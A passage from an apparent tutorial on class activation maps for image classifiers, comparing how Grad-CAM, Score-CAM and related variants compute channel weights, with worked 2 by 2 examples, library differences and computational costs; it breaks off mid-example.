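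The sign of the gradients matters. In an experiment where only positive gradients passed back through each ReLU, the localisation error rose to 83.95 percent. This suggests that negative gradients help to separate one class from another.

### Why the logit and the last convolutional layer?

Using the logit avoids a numerical problem. The gradient of the probability $p^c$ is

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p^c\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_m p^m \frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

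where $m$ runs over all the classes. When $p^c$ is close to 1, the sum nearly equals the term before it, and the difference almost vanishes. Grad-CAM then produces an almost black map for exactly the images that the network is most confident about. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports such dark maps and suggests removing the softmax as one remedy. Normalising doesn't always rescue them, because software often adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and the constant can be larger than the map's values. Anyone who gets a blank map for a confident prediction should check whether the code starts from the probability.

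Using the logit also has drawbacks. In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) object that adding the same constant to every class's map changes the CAM but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Grad-CAM ignores this constant because its gradient is zero, but adding the same set of weights to every class in the last linear layer could still change the channel weights and heatmaps without changing any probabilities. The logit's gradient also doesn't depend on how high the other logits are, which helps explain why the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog after VGG-16 had assigned almost all the probability to "airliner".

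Selvaraju and colleagues also tried earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, and the maps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse the further back they went. In a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM located the cat and the dog from the last group of layers but failed in earlier groups, which had a finer grid. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to the earlier layers' smaller windows and less meaningful features. Grad-CAM's use of a single weight for each channel probably also contributes. If a channel responds to edges on both animals, any weight that highlights the cat's edges also highlights the dog's. A map can separate two classes only if the layer has channels that respond mostly to one of them.

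### What the ReLU removes

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU because they want only the regions that support the target class, and they expect negative regions to belong to other classes. Leaving out the ReLU raised their localisation error from 59.65 to 74.98 percent.

Part of that increase may come from how software rescales a map with negative values. A common formula, min-max normalisation, subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range. Without the ReLU, the lowest value in the 2 by 2 example is −1 and the range is 3, so the map becomes

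$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.17\\0.67&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top-right cell had a value of −0.5, meaning evidence against the class. Its value is now 0.17, which exceeds the 15 percent threshold that Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw their boxes.

Grad-CAM applies the ReLU after the summation, so positive and negative evidence within a cell cancel first. If one channel contributes 2 to a cell and another contributes −2, the cell gets zero, the same value as an empty patch of background, even though the evidence there may conflict more than anywhere else in the image. If the sum is negative in every cell, the whole map is blank.

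Kim, Koo and colleagues object that the ReLU discards useful information, and they got their best results without it. However, they also changed the weights and the way the map is enlarged, so their finding may not apply to ordinary Grad-CAM.

### What enlarging the map hides

Bilinear interpolation computes each pixel's value from the four nearest cells and gives closer cells more influence. If we enlarge the map from the 2 by 2 example, the point midway between the two top cells gets a value of 1, and the centre of the image gets 0.75, the average of all four cells. The network computed neither of these values, and interpolation supplies at least 99.6 percent of the values in a VGG-16 heatmap. *CAMERAS* gives a figure of 99.9 percent for a ResNet.

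The coarse grid affects small and thin objects most. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the method missed some bicycles, and they suspected that the grid was too coarse for such thin shapes. *FeatUp* (2024) tries to address this by enlarging the features before the map is computed. This can add real detail, which interpolation cannot, but it requires training a separate upsampler.

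Enlarging the heatmap also hides how far each cell's 196-pixel window extends beyond the cell. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for the window's position. For the top-left cell, 90 of the window's 196 columns lie outside the photograph, in the padding the network adds around the edges.

Pixels near the middle of the window influence a cell much more than pixels at its edge. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that this influence follows a bell curve and is concentrated in a fraction of the window. Kim, Koo and colleagues measured the curve for VGG-16's last feature maps by averaging gradients over many images, and found standard deviations of 31.8 pixels horizontally and 33.4 vertically. About nine-tenths of the influence on a cell therefore comes from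 a square about 130 pixels (eight cells) wide, so a red patch over a cat's ear could partly reflect its eyes or whiskers.

They propose an enlargement that takes this into account. Each cell spreads its value over the image in a bell curve of the measured width:

$$L^c_{xy} = \sum_{i,j} L^c_{ij}\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{(x-16i)^2}{2\sigma_X^2}-\frac{(y-16j)^2}{2\sigma_Y^2}\right]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are pixel positions, $i$ and $j$ index the cells along the same two axes, and 16 is the distance in pixels between adjacent cells. This map is blurrier than an ordinary Grad-CAM map, but the blur reflects real uncertainty about where the evidence was.

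To test the method, they dimmed each photograph wherever its heatmap was low and measured how far the network's confidence fell. The average drop was 21.9 percent with their maps and 46.6 percent with Grad-CAM. Much of this advantage came from their maps highlighting a larger area, which left more of the photograph visible. When every method had to keep half of the pixels, the drops were 39.9 and 47.9 percent. Their maps also used a separate gradient for each cell, so the remaining difference isn't due to the bell curve alone.

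### What normalising hides

Normalising gives the strongest cell of every map a value of 1, however weak it was originally. Suppose a second image produces activations one tenth as large in the 2 by 2 network. The logit falls from 2 to 0.2 and the map becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by the largest value gives 1 and 0.5 in the left column, as before, so the two heatmaps are identical even though one image has ten times as much evidence for the class as the other.

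*Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) arranged images in order of the model's confidence and compared their maps by eye. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps did not fade as the confidence fell, but maps that shared one intensity scale did. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) measured a similar effect in maps that show where an image contains a particular concept. It used 200 images containing a small tag and 200 images of the same class without the tag. Scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum substantially raised the values on the images without the tag.

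A simple remedy is to use one divisor for a whole set of images. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends the 99th percentile of all the values in the set, because a single extreme value would otherwise darken every map. For a single image, the person making the heatmap can print the logit, the probability and the map's largest value before normalisation next to the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues applied a threshold to that largest value to decide whether a class was present in the image.

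A common scale makes maps comparable, but the values are still hard to interpret. Kim, Choe and colleagues tried to put a normalised CAM value into words. Their best attempt was roughly "the feature value at this position before pooling and softmax, relative to the largest such value in the image", which they considered hard to communicate even to experts. The value is not a probability, and a cell with a value of 0.8 in a Grad-CAM map does not supply 80 percent of the evidence.

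### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM's ability to separate classes with the fine detail of Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplied the two maps pixel by pixel:

$$G^c_{xy} = L^c_{xy}\,B^c_{xy}$$

Here $L^c$ is the enlarged Grad-CAM map and $B^c$ is the Guided Backpropagation map. A pixel scores high only if it is high in both. For "tiger cat", the dog's outline disappears because the Grad-CAM map is close to zero there, leaving the cat's stripes, ears and eyes in sharp detail. Using Deconvolution instead of Guided Backpropagation gave similar results but more visual artefacts.

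The class-specific part of such a picture comes from the Grad-CAM map, which is as coarse as before, and the stripes come from Guided Backpropagation, which barely distinguishes the two classes. The picture therefore doesn't show that VGG-16 recognised the cat by its stripes. Draelos and Carin cite earlier experiments in which Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation both failed randomisation tests that plain Grad-CAM passed. Multiplying the two maps makes the result easier to look at, but may also make it less faithful.

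### Negating the gradient

Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the evidence against the target class. The channel weights become $-\alpha^c_k$, and the remaining steps stay the same:

$$L^{c,-} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(-\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

This map shows exactly what the ReLU removed from the ordinary one. In the 2 by 2 example, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

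Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in the highlighted regions should make the network more confident in the target class. They illustrate it with a photograph of a cat and a dog. In the small network, removing the second channel's activation at the top right raises the logit from 2 to 4. But removing its activation at the bottom right, where the map is highest, doesn't change the logit, because the head doesn't use that row.

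The name is an overstatement, because the calculation doesn't involve removing anything from the image or running the network on a changed image. The map is estimated from the same averaged gradients as ordinary Grad-CAM and can be wrong for the same reasons. Covering the highlighted region and running the network again tests this estimate more directly and takes only one more forward pass.

Normalising the two maps separately can also make comparisons between them misleading. In the example, the strongest evidence for the class is 2 and the strongest evidence against it is 1, but both would appear in the same deep red. Dividing both maps by 2 would preserve the difference.

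## Computing a Score-CAM heatmap

Score-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but gets the channel weights by masking the photograph instead of using gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed this because they saw two problems with gradients, saturation and what they call false confidence.

### The case against gradients

Saturation can affect channels as well as pixels. If a later ReLU has a negative input, or a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) has levelled off, little or no gradient passes back through it. Grad-CAM may then give a channel a weight near zero even though removing the channel would lower the score a lot.

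False confidence means a channel has a high Grad-CAM weight but its region barely raises the class score. Wang and colleagues took three feature maps with weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 and masked a photograph with each in turn. The map with the highest weight, which covered the head, raised the score least. The researchers suspect averaging the gradients and saturation cause this.

I think this example is less damaging than it looks. A Grad-CAM weight measures the effect of one unit of activation, so a channel's contribution also depends on how active the channel is. In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, a channel with a learned weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the logit, while one with a weight of 1 and an average activation of 3 adds 3. The channel with the higher weight contributes less, and Grad-CAM accounts for this by multiplying the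 weights by the activations before adding them up. The masking experiment also tests a region rather than a channel, since every channel responds to whatever is still visible.

### The algorithm

The full procedure is:

1. Choose a target class $c$ and a layer, usually the last convolutional one. Run the photograph $X$ through the network and keep the layer's feature maps $A^k$.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph, which gives $U^k$.
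3. Rescale each enlarged map to run from 0 to 1. This is the mask:

$$H^k = \frac{U^k - \min U^k}{\max U^k - \min U^k}$$

4. Multiply the photograph by each mask, pixel by pixel, and run the network on every result.
5. Record how far each class score exceeds the score of a baseline image $X_b$. Wang and colleagues call this the channel-wise increase of confidence:

$$S^c_k = f^c(X \odot H^k) - f^c(X_b)$$

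6. Apply a softmax across the channels to get the channel weights:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{e^{S^c_k}}{\sum_j e^{S^c_j}}$$

7. Add up the original feature maps with these weights, and replace negative values with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

8. Enlarge, normalise and colour the map, as in Grad-CAM.

Step 6 applies the formula that turns logits into probabilities, but over the 512 channels of one layer instead of the 1,000 classes. Step 7 uses the original feature maps, not the masks, so a weakly active channel adds little to the heatmap even if its weight is high.

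If a channel is zero everywhere, its maximum equals its minimum, and the formula in step 3 divides zero by zero. Some software guards against this. Without a guard, the channel gets an undefined score, and the softmax then makes every other weight undefined too.

The masks turn hidden regions black in some implementations, but Wang and colleagues subtract the average colour of the training images before a photograph enters the network, so a pixel value of zero stands for a dull grey. The masked photographs look unnatural in both cases, as they do in other masking methods.

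Score-CAM resembles RISE but makes its masks from the network's feature maps instead of drawing them at random, so it needs access to those maps, though not to the gradients.

### The 2 by 2 network again

Both feature maps in the earlier 2 by 2 example run from 0 to 4, so dividing by 4 gives the masks (shown before enlargement):

$$H^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

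The example doesn't include the layers that produced the feature maps, so we have to make up the scores of the masked images. Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.02 for the baseline image, 0.60 for the photograph behind the first mask and 0.10 behind the second. The rises are 0.58 and 0.08, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.622 and 0.378. The map is

$$0.622\,A^1 + 0.378\,A^2 \approx \begin{pmatrix}2.49&0.76\\1.24&1.51\end{pmatrix}$$

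After division by the largest value, the bottom-right cell has a value of 0.61. Grad-CAM gave it zero.

Now suppose the software records logits, and that these rise by 3.0 and 0.5. The weights become 0.92 and 0.08, and the map is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.70&0.15\\1.85&0.30\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-right cell now has a value of only 0.08 after normalising. The two heatmaps come from the same network and photograph, yet one has a strong patch at the bottom right and the other has almost nothing there.

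### What the softmax across channels does

The softmax has three effects that are easy to miss. To begin with, it makes the baseline irrelevant. Write $f_k$ for the class score behind mask $k$ and $b$ for the baseline's score. Then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{f_k-b}}{\sum_j e^{f_j-b}} = \frac{e^{-b}\,e^{f_k}}{e^{-b}\sum_j e^{f_j}} = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the weights. In the example, the masked probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10 give the same weights as the rises of 0.58 and 0.08. The choice of baseline image therefore can't affect a Score-CAM map, although it matters a great deal in Integrated Gradients. The colour that fills the hidden regions can affect the map, because it changes the masked photographs.

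The softmax also makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against the class. If the second masked photograph had a probability of zero, below the baseline's 0.02, its channel would still get a weight of 0.35. Wang and colleagues apply the final ReLU to keep only features with a positive influence on the class, but it can't remove the others. Feature maps that have already passed through a ReLU contain no negative numbers, so their sum with positive weights can't be negative and the final ReLU changes nothing. It matters only if the maps contain negative values, for example because the software reads them before the layer's own ReLU. In Grad-CAM, reversing the sign of the weights gives a map of evidence against the class, but in Score-CAM it would give a blank picture if the maps have no negative values.

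The last effect depends on whether the scores are probabilities. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so for any two channels

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = e^{\,p_i - p_j} \le e \approx 2.72$$

This is a severe limit when there are hundreds of channels. Suppose VGG-16 gives the class a probability of 1 for one of its 512 masked photographs and 0 for the other 511. The one useful channel gets a weight of $e/(e+511)$, or about 0.5 percent of the total, compared with 0.2 percent in a plain average. The limit is worse for an unlikely class. If the class's probability is never above 0.01 for any masked photograph, the largest and smallest weights differ by about 1 percent at most, and the heatmap is practically a plain average of the feature maps. Two unlikely classes would then have nearly identical heatmaps, the fault that led people away from pixel gradients.

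Logits can cause the opposite problem. If one channel's logit is 10 points above those of the other 511, that channel gets about 98 percent of the weight, and the heatmap shows little more than that channel's feature map.

### Logit or probability?

The Score-CAM paper is inconsistent about which score to use. It calls $f^c$ the logit of class $c$ in a comment in its algorithm, but defines the network's output as a probability distribution. In a passage on normalisation, it recommends "post-softmax" values without specifying whether the softmax runs across classes or channels.

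In the experiment accompanying that passage, Wang and colleagues mapped "tiger cat" in a photograph of a dog and a cat. The map highlighted both animals when they used plain logits as weights, while post-softmax weights separated the two. This result fits both readings of "softmax". Logits of 10 and 12.5, for example, are nearly equal as weights, but a softmax across channels makes the second weight about 12 times the first. A softmax over classes can also give very different probabilities when the logits are close.

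Programmers have had to choose for themselves. Wang and colleagues' repository lists several versions by other people, and these don't agree:

- TorchCAM, a library for the PyTorch framework, subtracts the unmasked photograph's logit from each masked photograph's logit and applies a softmax across channels. The subtraction cancels. A comment in the code still calls the result a probability.
- An older version of pytorch-grad-cam, another widely used library, takes the model's raw output, which is a logit for most PyTorch classifiers. It applies the softmax across channels and has no baseline. It also has no guard against silent channels.
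- tf-keras-vis, a library for TensorFlow, uses the class probability directly as the weight, with no softmax across channels and no baseline.
- InterpretDL, a library for PaddlePaddle, does the same and leaves out the final ReLU.
- *Explainable AI interpreting the classification using score CAM*, a MATLAB version, subtracts a baseline from the classifier's scores and then applies a softmax across channels. MATLAB classifiers normally return probabilities, so the limit of 2.72 applies. It also multiplies the mask by the raw photograph, so hidden regions turn black instead of grey.

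The example shows how much this matters:

| Rule for the weights | Software | Weights in the 2 by 2 example | Bottom-right cell after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, softmax across channels | TorchCAM, pytorch-grad-cam | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Probabilities, used directly | tf-keras-vis, InterpretDL | 0.60 and 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Probabilities, softmax across channels | MATLAB version | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.61 |

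The rule in the middle row seems the safest to me. It can give an irrelevant channel a weight close to zero, and it doesn't exaggerate small differences between logits. But because it uses probabilities, a mask can raise the weight for "boxer" merely by hiding the cat.

If a classifier already ends in a softmax, the weighting rule can change without any warning. pytorch-grad-cam then receives probabilities instead of logits and produces the nearly uniform weights in the bottom row. tf-keras-vis applies its own softmax across classes, so the model's outputs go through softmax twice, and again no weight can exceed another by more than a factor of 2.72.

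A tf-keras-vis user, amirro1 (2024), reported in *scorecam seems to be weighting all feature maps equally* that the softmax set every channel weight to 1, even though the masked images' scores varied. The classifier probably had only one output, as is common for yes-or-no questions, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. With equal weights, the heatmap is a plain sum of the feature maps. It still looks plausible because that sum tends to be high wherever the image has a lot of content. Printing the smallest and largest channel weights quickly reveals the problem.

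### One forward pass per channel

Score-CAM needs one forward pass to get the feature maps and another for each channel of the chosen layer. This takes 512 masked photographs for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50, whose last layer has 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

The time this takes depends on the hardware, because a graphics processor can handle many masked photographs at once. TorchCAM's README gives timings for ResNet-18, a smaller network with 512 channels in its last layer. On a laptop's graphics processor, Grad-CAM took 3.7 milliseconds and Score-CAM took 305, or about 82 times as long. On the laptop's main processor, Grad-CAM took 41 milliseconds and Score-CAM took 6.8 seconds. A few hundred milliseconds is no obstacle for a single image, but at 6.8 seconds each, thousands of images would take hours.

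As with occlusion and RISE, the same passes supply the maps for every class, because the masks don't depend on the target class.

Several later methods reduce the number of passes. The Faster Score-CAM option in tf-keras-vis keeps only the feature maps that vary most from cell to cell. This selection ignores the target class, so it could drop a weakly active but important channel. Eshghi and colleagues describe three other approaches. Cluster-CAM groups similar feature maps, and ReciproCAM alters positions in the feature maps instead of masking the photograph. gScoreCAM, designed for CLIP (a model that matches images to text), uses gradients to pick the most promising channels, although Score-CAM was designed to avoid gradients. It scores only those channels, which makes it about eight times as fast as Score-CAM on CLIP.

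### SS-CAM

SS-CAM modifies Score-CAM by averaging over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does. In *SS-CAM*, Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) noticed that a Score-CAM map for a bull mastiff spread well beyond the dog, and suspected that a ReLU was the cause. The positive weights seem to me a more likely cause, because they let every active channel contribute to the map, including those that respond to the background.

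In SS-CAM, the weight of a channel is its average score over $N$ noisy copies. One version adds the noise to the feature map before masking, and the other adds it to the masked photograph. Wang, Naidu and colleagues used 35 copies for their pictures and 10 for most of their measurements. With VGG-16, that comes to 17,920 or 5,120 forward passes per photograph.

The measured gains are too small to justify this. One test compared how well the network's confidence held up when it was given only the highlighted parts of a photograph. The first version beat Score-CAM in 49.8 percent of cases, and the second did in 47.8 percent. Ten people with no background in the field chose the second version's maps in 20.6 percent of answers and Score-CAM's in 14.9 percent, but their choices are evidence only about how the maps look.

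The amount of noise may be part of the problem. Wang, Naidu and colleagues set its standard deviation to 2. In TorchCAM's implementation, the mask runs from 0 to 1 before this noise is added, so the standard deviation is twice the mask's full range. SmoothGrad worked best with far weaker noise.

### Poly-CAM

Score-CAM measures what happens when the network sees only a channel's region. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, add the reverse test, which hides the region and leaves everything else visible. The weight is the resulting drop in the class probability:

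$$w^-_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(X) - f(X \odot (1 - H^k))\big)$$

Showing a region alone and hiding it detect different kinds of evidence. In the earlier example, a score of 1 needs only one of a cat's two ears. Showing one ear alone gives the full score, so Score-CAM's test detects it, but hiding one ear has no effect. If the network instead needs both ears, with the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$, showing one ear alone gives 0, so Score-CAM's test misses it, but hiding either ear lowers the score from 1 to 0.

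Englebert and colleagues therefore also combine the two:

$$w^{\pm}_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(X) + f(X \odot H^k) - f(X \odot (1 - H^k))\big)$$

With this formula, each ear gets a weight of 1 in both networks, and a mask that shows only background gets 0. Since there is no softmax across channels, an irrelevant channel can contribute nothing to the map. The weights still can't be negative, so the map doesn't show evidence against the class.

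Poly-CAM also produces a finer map by using the last layer of each of VGG-16's five blocks. It starts with the 14 by 14 heatmap, doubles its width and height, and multiplies it by a finer heatmap from the previous block. Before multiplying, it divides each value in the finer heatmap by the average of its neighbourhood, so that it adds local detail without changing which areas are strong overall. After four rounds, the map has 224 by 224 cells.

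The five layers have 1,472 channels in total. A single test needs one forward pass per channel, while the combined weights need two, for a total of 2,944. The extra detail also comes from early layers, which separate classes poorly, so it calls for the same caution as the detail in Guided Grad-CAM.

### ScoreCAM++

*Reliable or Deceptive?* (Mitra, Sukul and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at a conference workshop the following year as *ScoreCAM++*, changes how a feature map becomes a mask by replacing the rescaling in step 3 with the function tanh. Tanh leaves 0 at 0, turns 1 into 0.76 and brings larger numbers ever closer to 1. The method also applies tanh to the feature maps before the final sum. The aim is to strengthen high activations and suppress low ones.

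With large activations, tanh does something else. In the 2 by 2 network, Score-CAM's first mask has values of 1 and 0.5 in its left column. With tanh, an activation of 4 becomes 1.00 and an activation of 2 becomes 0.96, so the weaker cell is now almost as bright as the stronger one. If the channel weights stay at 0.62 and 0.38, the normalised maps are

$$\text{Score-CAM: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0.30\\0.50&0.61\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{ScoreCAM++: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0.59\\0.96&0.61\end{pmatrix}$$

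The second map covers more of the image. It suppresses only activations that are small in absolute terms, so its effect depends on how large a network's activations are. It has one advantage over Score-CAM, which rescales even a nearly inactive channel into a full-strength mask.

Mitra and colleagues report better results than Score-CAM. On 2,000 photographs with VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, confidence dropped by an average of 7.28 percent when the network was given only the highlighted evidence, compared with 12.75 percent for Score-CAM. Some of this improvement may come from larger highlighted areas, as in the similar test by Kim, Koo and colleagues.

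The Score-CAM paper's formula for the weights subtracts the unmasked photograph's score from the masked photograph's score and has no softmax across channels. Masking usually lowers the score of a confidently classified photograph, so most weights would be negative and the final ReLU would leave the map almost blank. The paper's published maps are not blank, so its code presumably applies a softmax across channels, in which case the subtraction cancels, as it does in TorchCAM.

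## Choosing a variant, a layer and a target for the network at hand

Most other CAM methods also add up weighted feature maps, so they are easiest to compare by their weights. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) put most of the formulas into one notation in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. In the table, $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to the activation $A^k_{ij}$, $S_k$ is the sum of all activations in feature map $k$, and $y^c_{-k}$ is the logit when that map is set to zero.

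| Method | Weight of feature map $k$ | Passes for one map | Reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | $\sum_{i,j} \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})}{2+g^k_{ij}S_k}$ | 1 forward, 1 backward | Several objects of one class |
| XGrad-CAM | $\frac{1}{S_k}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$ | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients count most where the channel is active |
| Ablation-CAM | $(y^c-y^c_{-k})/y^c$ | 1 forward, then 1 partial forward per channel | Gradients are saturated or unavailable |
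| HiResCAM | $g^k_{ij}$, separately for each cell | 1 forward, 1 backward | Exact if one linear layer follows |
| LayerCAM | $\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$, separately for each cell | 1 forward, 1 backward | Earlier layers, small objects |
| Eigen-CAM | $v_k$, from the first principal component of the maps | 1 forward | Finding the main object without a class |
| Opti-CAM | $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta)_k$, with $\beta$ chosen to maximise the masked photograph's score | 1 forward and 1 backward per search step | One mask that keeps the score high |

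The original Grad-CAM++ formula contains second and third derivatives. These are zero for the logit of a ReLU network, so the method differentiates $e^{y^c}$ instead. This gives the form in the table, apart from a constant factor that normalising removes.

### One weight per map or one per cell

In the 2 by 2 network from the Grad-CAM example, the two channel weights are 0.5 and −0.25 in Grad-CAM, 0.25 and 0 in Grad-CAM++, 0.67 and −0.33 in XGrad-CAM, and 2 and −1 in Ablation-CAM. After the ReLU and normalising, all four methods give the map on the left. HiResCAM and LayerCAM give the one on the right:

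$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The head doesn't use the bottom row, so the map on the right is correct. A method that gives each feature map a single weight can't produce this map, however it computes that weight. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes this error as a violation of the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for anything that has no effect on the output.

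Before the ReLU, HiResCAM's values here are 4 and −2 in the top row and zero below, which add up to the logit of 2. Draelos and Carin prove that the values at the last convolutional layer always add up to the logit, apart from the bias, if a single fully connected layer follows. LayerCAM drops negative gradients before adding the channels. If one channel contributes 3 to a cell and another −2, HiResCAM gives the cell 1 and LayerCAM gives it 3.

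The choice of variant can change what a doctor would conclude. In a study of chest CT scans by Draelos and Carin, HiResCAM maps for two lung findings stayed on the lungs, while Grad-CAM maps from the same model highlighted the body wall and the heart. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eight CAM methods on a network that could not use the bottom of the image, only HiResCAM left that part blank. Grad-CAM's tendency to spread is sometimes useful for locating objects when it doesn't matter how the network recognised them. Draelos and Carin found that its maps overlapped slightly better with the outlines of objects than HiResCAM's did.

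### When the variants coincide

On many networks, the choice between Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM makes no difference. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet end in average pooling and one linear layer, so all three methods reduce to the original CAM. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) compared several variants by how far the network's confidence fell when its input contained only the highlighted parts of a photograph. For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM had the same results to two decimal places, 46.38 percent on birds and 29.53 percent on cars. For VGG-16, the results on cars differed, at 56.10 percent for Grad-CAM and 50.59 percent for XGrad-CAM.

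Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM do differ from CAM on such networks, in opposite directions. If channel $k$ has a positive learned weight $w$ and an average activation $\bar{A}$, its weight is $w/(2+w\bar{A})$ in Grad-CAM++ and $w\bar{A}/y^c$ in Ablation-CAM, where $y^c$ is the target class's logit. Suppose one channel responds to a large dog and another to a small one, both with $w = 2$, and their average activations are 3 and 0.1. Grad-CAM++ gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.91, which brings out the small dog. This fits the aim of *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017), which was to show several objects of the same class. Ablation-CAM gives the large dog's channel 30 times the weight of the other. If the logit is negative, every Ablation-CAM weight changes sign and the map shows the evidence against the class.

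Ablation-CAM needs less computation than Score-CAM, because each of its runs can start at the chosen layer instead of at the photograph.

### Eigen-CAM and Opti-CAM

Eigen-CAM finds the pattern that accounts for most of the variation in the feature maps and shows where that pattern is strong, without using a target class. In *Eigen-CAM*, Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) consider it an advantage that errors in the fully connected layers don't affect the map. This helps with locating an object, but a map that stays the same when the classifier gets the answer wrong can't explain the answer. *CAManim* (2023) shows an example where the target was a cat and Eigen-CAM highlighted the dog next to it. The method suits photographs with one main subject, and the caption shouldn't present the map as an explanation of a particular class.

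Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights whose combined map gives the highest class score when used to mask the image. Score-CAM tests each channel's mask separately, so it can miss channels that matter only together. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to adjust the search's learning rate and number of steps for their network. As in Score-CAM, the softmax rules out negative weights. Opti-CAM also has an advantage in any test that keeps the highlighted region and measures the class score, because it has already maximised a very similar score.

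HiResCAM is the best default for a network with one linear layer at the end, and on a ResNet ordinary Grad-CAM produces the same map. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so none of the gradient methods in the table has a guarantee for it. A large difference between VGG-16's Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps is a reason to cover the region where they differ and run the network again.

### What an earlier layer gains and loses

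An earlier layer has a finer grid, but each cell draws on a smaller part of the photograph. For VGG-16, repeating the earlier calculation of window sizes gives:

| Last layer of | Cells in the map | Width of a cell | Width of its window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 pixels | 40 pixels |
| Block 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 pixels | 92 pixels |
| Block 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | 196 pixels |

In a typical photograph, a 40-pixel window is too small to contain a whole cat, but it may contain some stripes or the edge of an ear. Channels in block 3 therefore respond to features that cats share with dogs, carpets and tree bark. This is consistent with Selvaraju and colleagues' observation that their "tiger cat" maps got worse layer by layer as they moved toward earlier layers.

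LayerCAM avoids one cause of this, the single weight per channel. It can weight an edge channel heavily over the cat and not at all over the dog, provided the gradients differ between the two. Eshghi and colleagues say this lets it collect fine detail from shallower layers, but warn that gradients become noisy in those layers and that higher resolution can amplify the noise. Draelos and Carin point out that HiResCAM applied at the input image is gradient times input, whose maps are too noisy to separate classes. Moving HiResCAM back one layer at a time therefore gradually turns a class activation map into a pixel map.

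Changing the formula is often safer than changing the layer. *On Thin Ice* (2025) used HiResCAM and LayerCAM for aerial images in which animals were small and partly hidden, but still took the feature maps from the last block of the detector's ResNet backbone. An earlier layer makes sense if the object is smaller than one or two cells of the feature map. A quick check is to make a map for a second class in the same photograph. If both maps look the same, the layer is probably too early.

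### The target decides the question

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the questions "Why Husky?", "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and "Why Dog?". Fur texture might be a good answer to the second question and irrelevant to the third. People who look at a heatmap often have a comparison in mind, but the usual target is the logit of a single class, which doesn't include one.

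The logit has a mathematical weakness too. Kim, Choe and colleagues objected that one can change a CAM without changing any probability, and Oh and Noh work this out for a single channel. Take a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, and add the same number $\delta$ to channel $k$'s weight for every class. With $\bar{A}^k$ as the channel's average activation, each logit becomes

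$$\tilde{y}^c = y^c + \delta\bar{A}^k$$

All the logits rise by the same amount, and the softmax cancels it:

$$\tilde{p}^c = \frac{e^{y^c+\delta\bar{A}^k}}{\sum_m e^{y^m+\delta\bar{A}^k}} = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_m e^{y^m}} = p^c$$

But the class activation map changes wherever the channel is active:

$$\tilde{M}^c_{ij} = M^c_{ij} + \delta A^k_{ij}$$

The two feature maps from the 2 by 2 example show how large the effect can be. Give "tiger cat" the weights 2 and −1 and "tabby" the weights 1 and −1. The logits are 1.5 and 0, so "tiger cat" has a probability of 0.82 if these are the only classes. Now add 3 to the second channel's weight for both classes. The logits become 6 and 4.5, and the probability is still 0.82. The map for "tiger cat" before and after the change is

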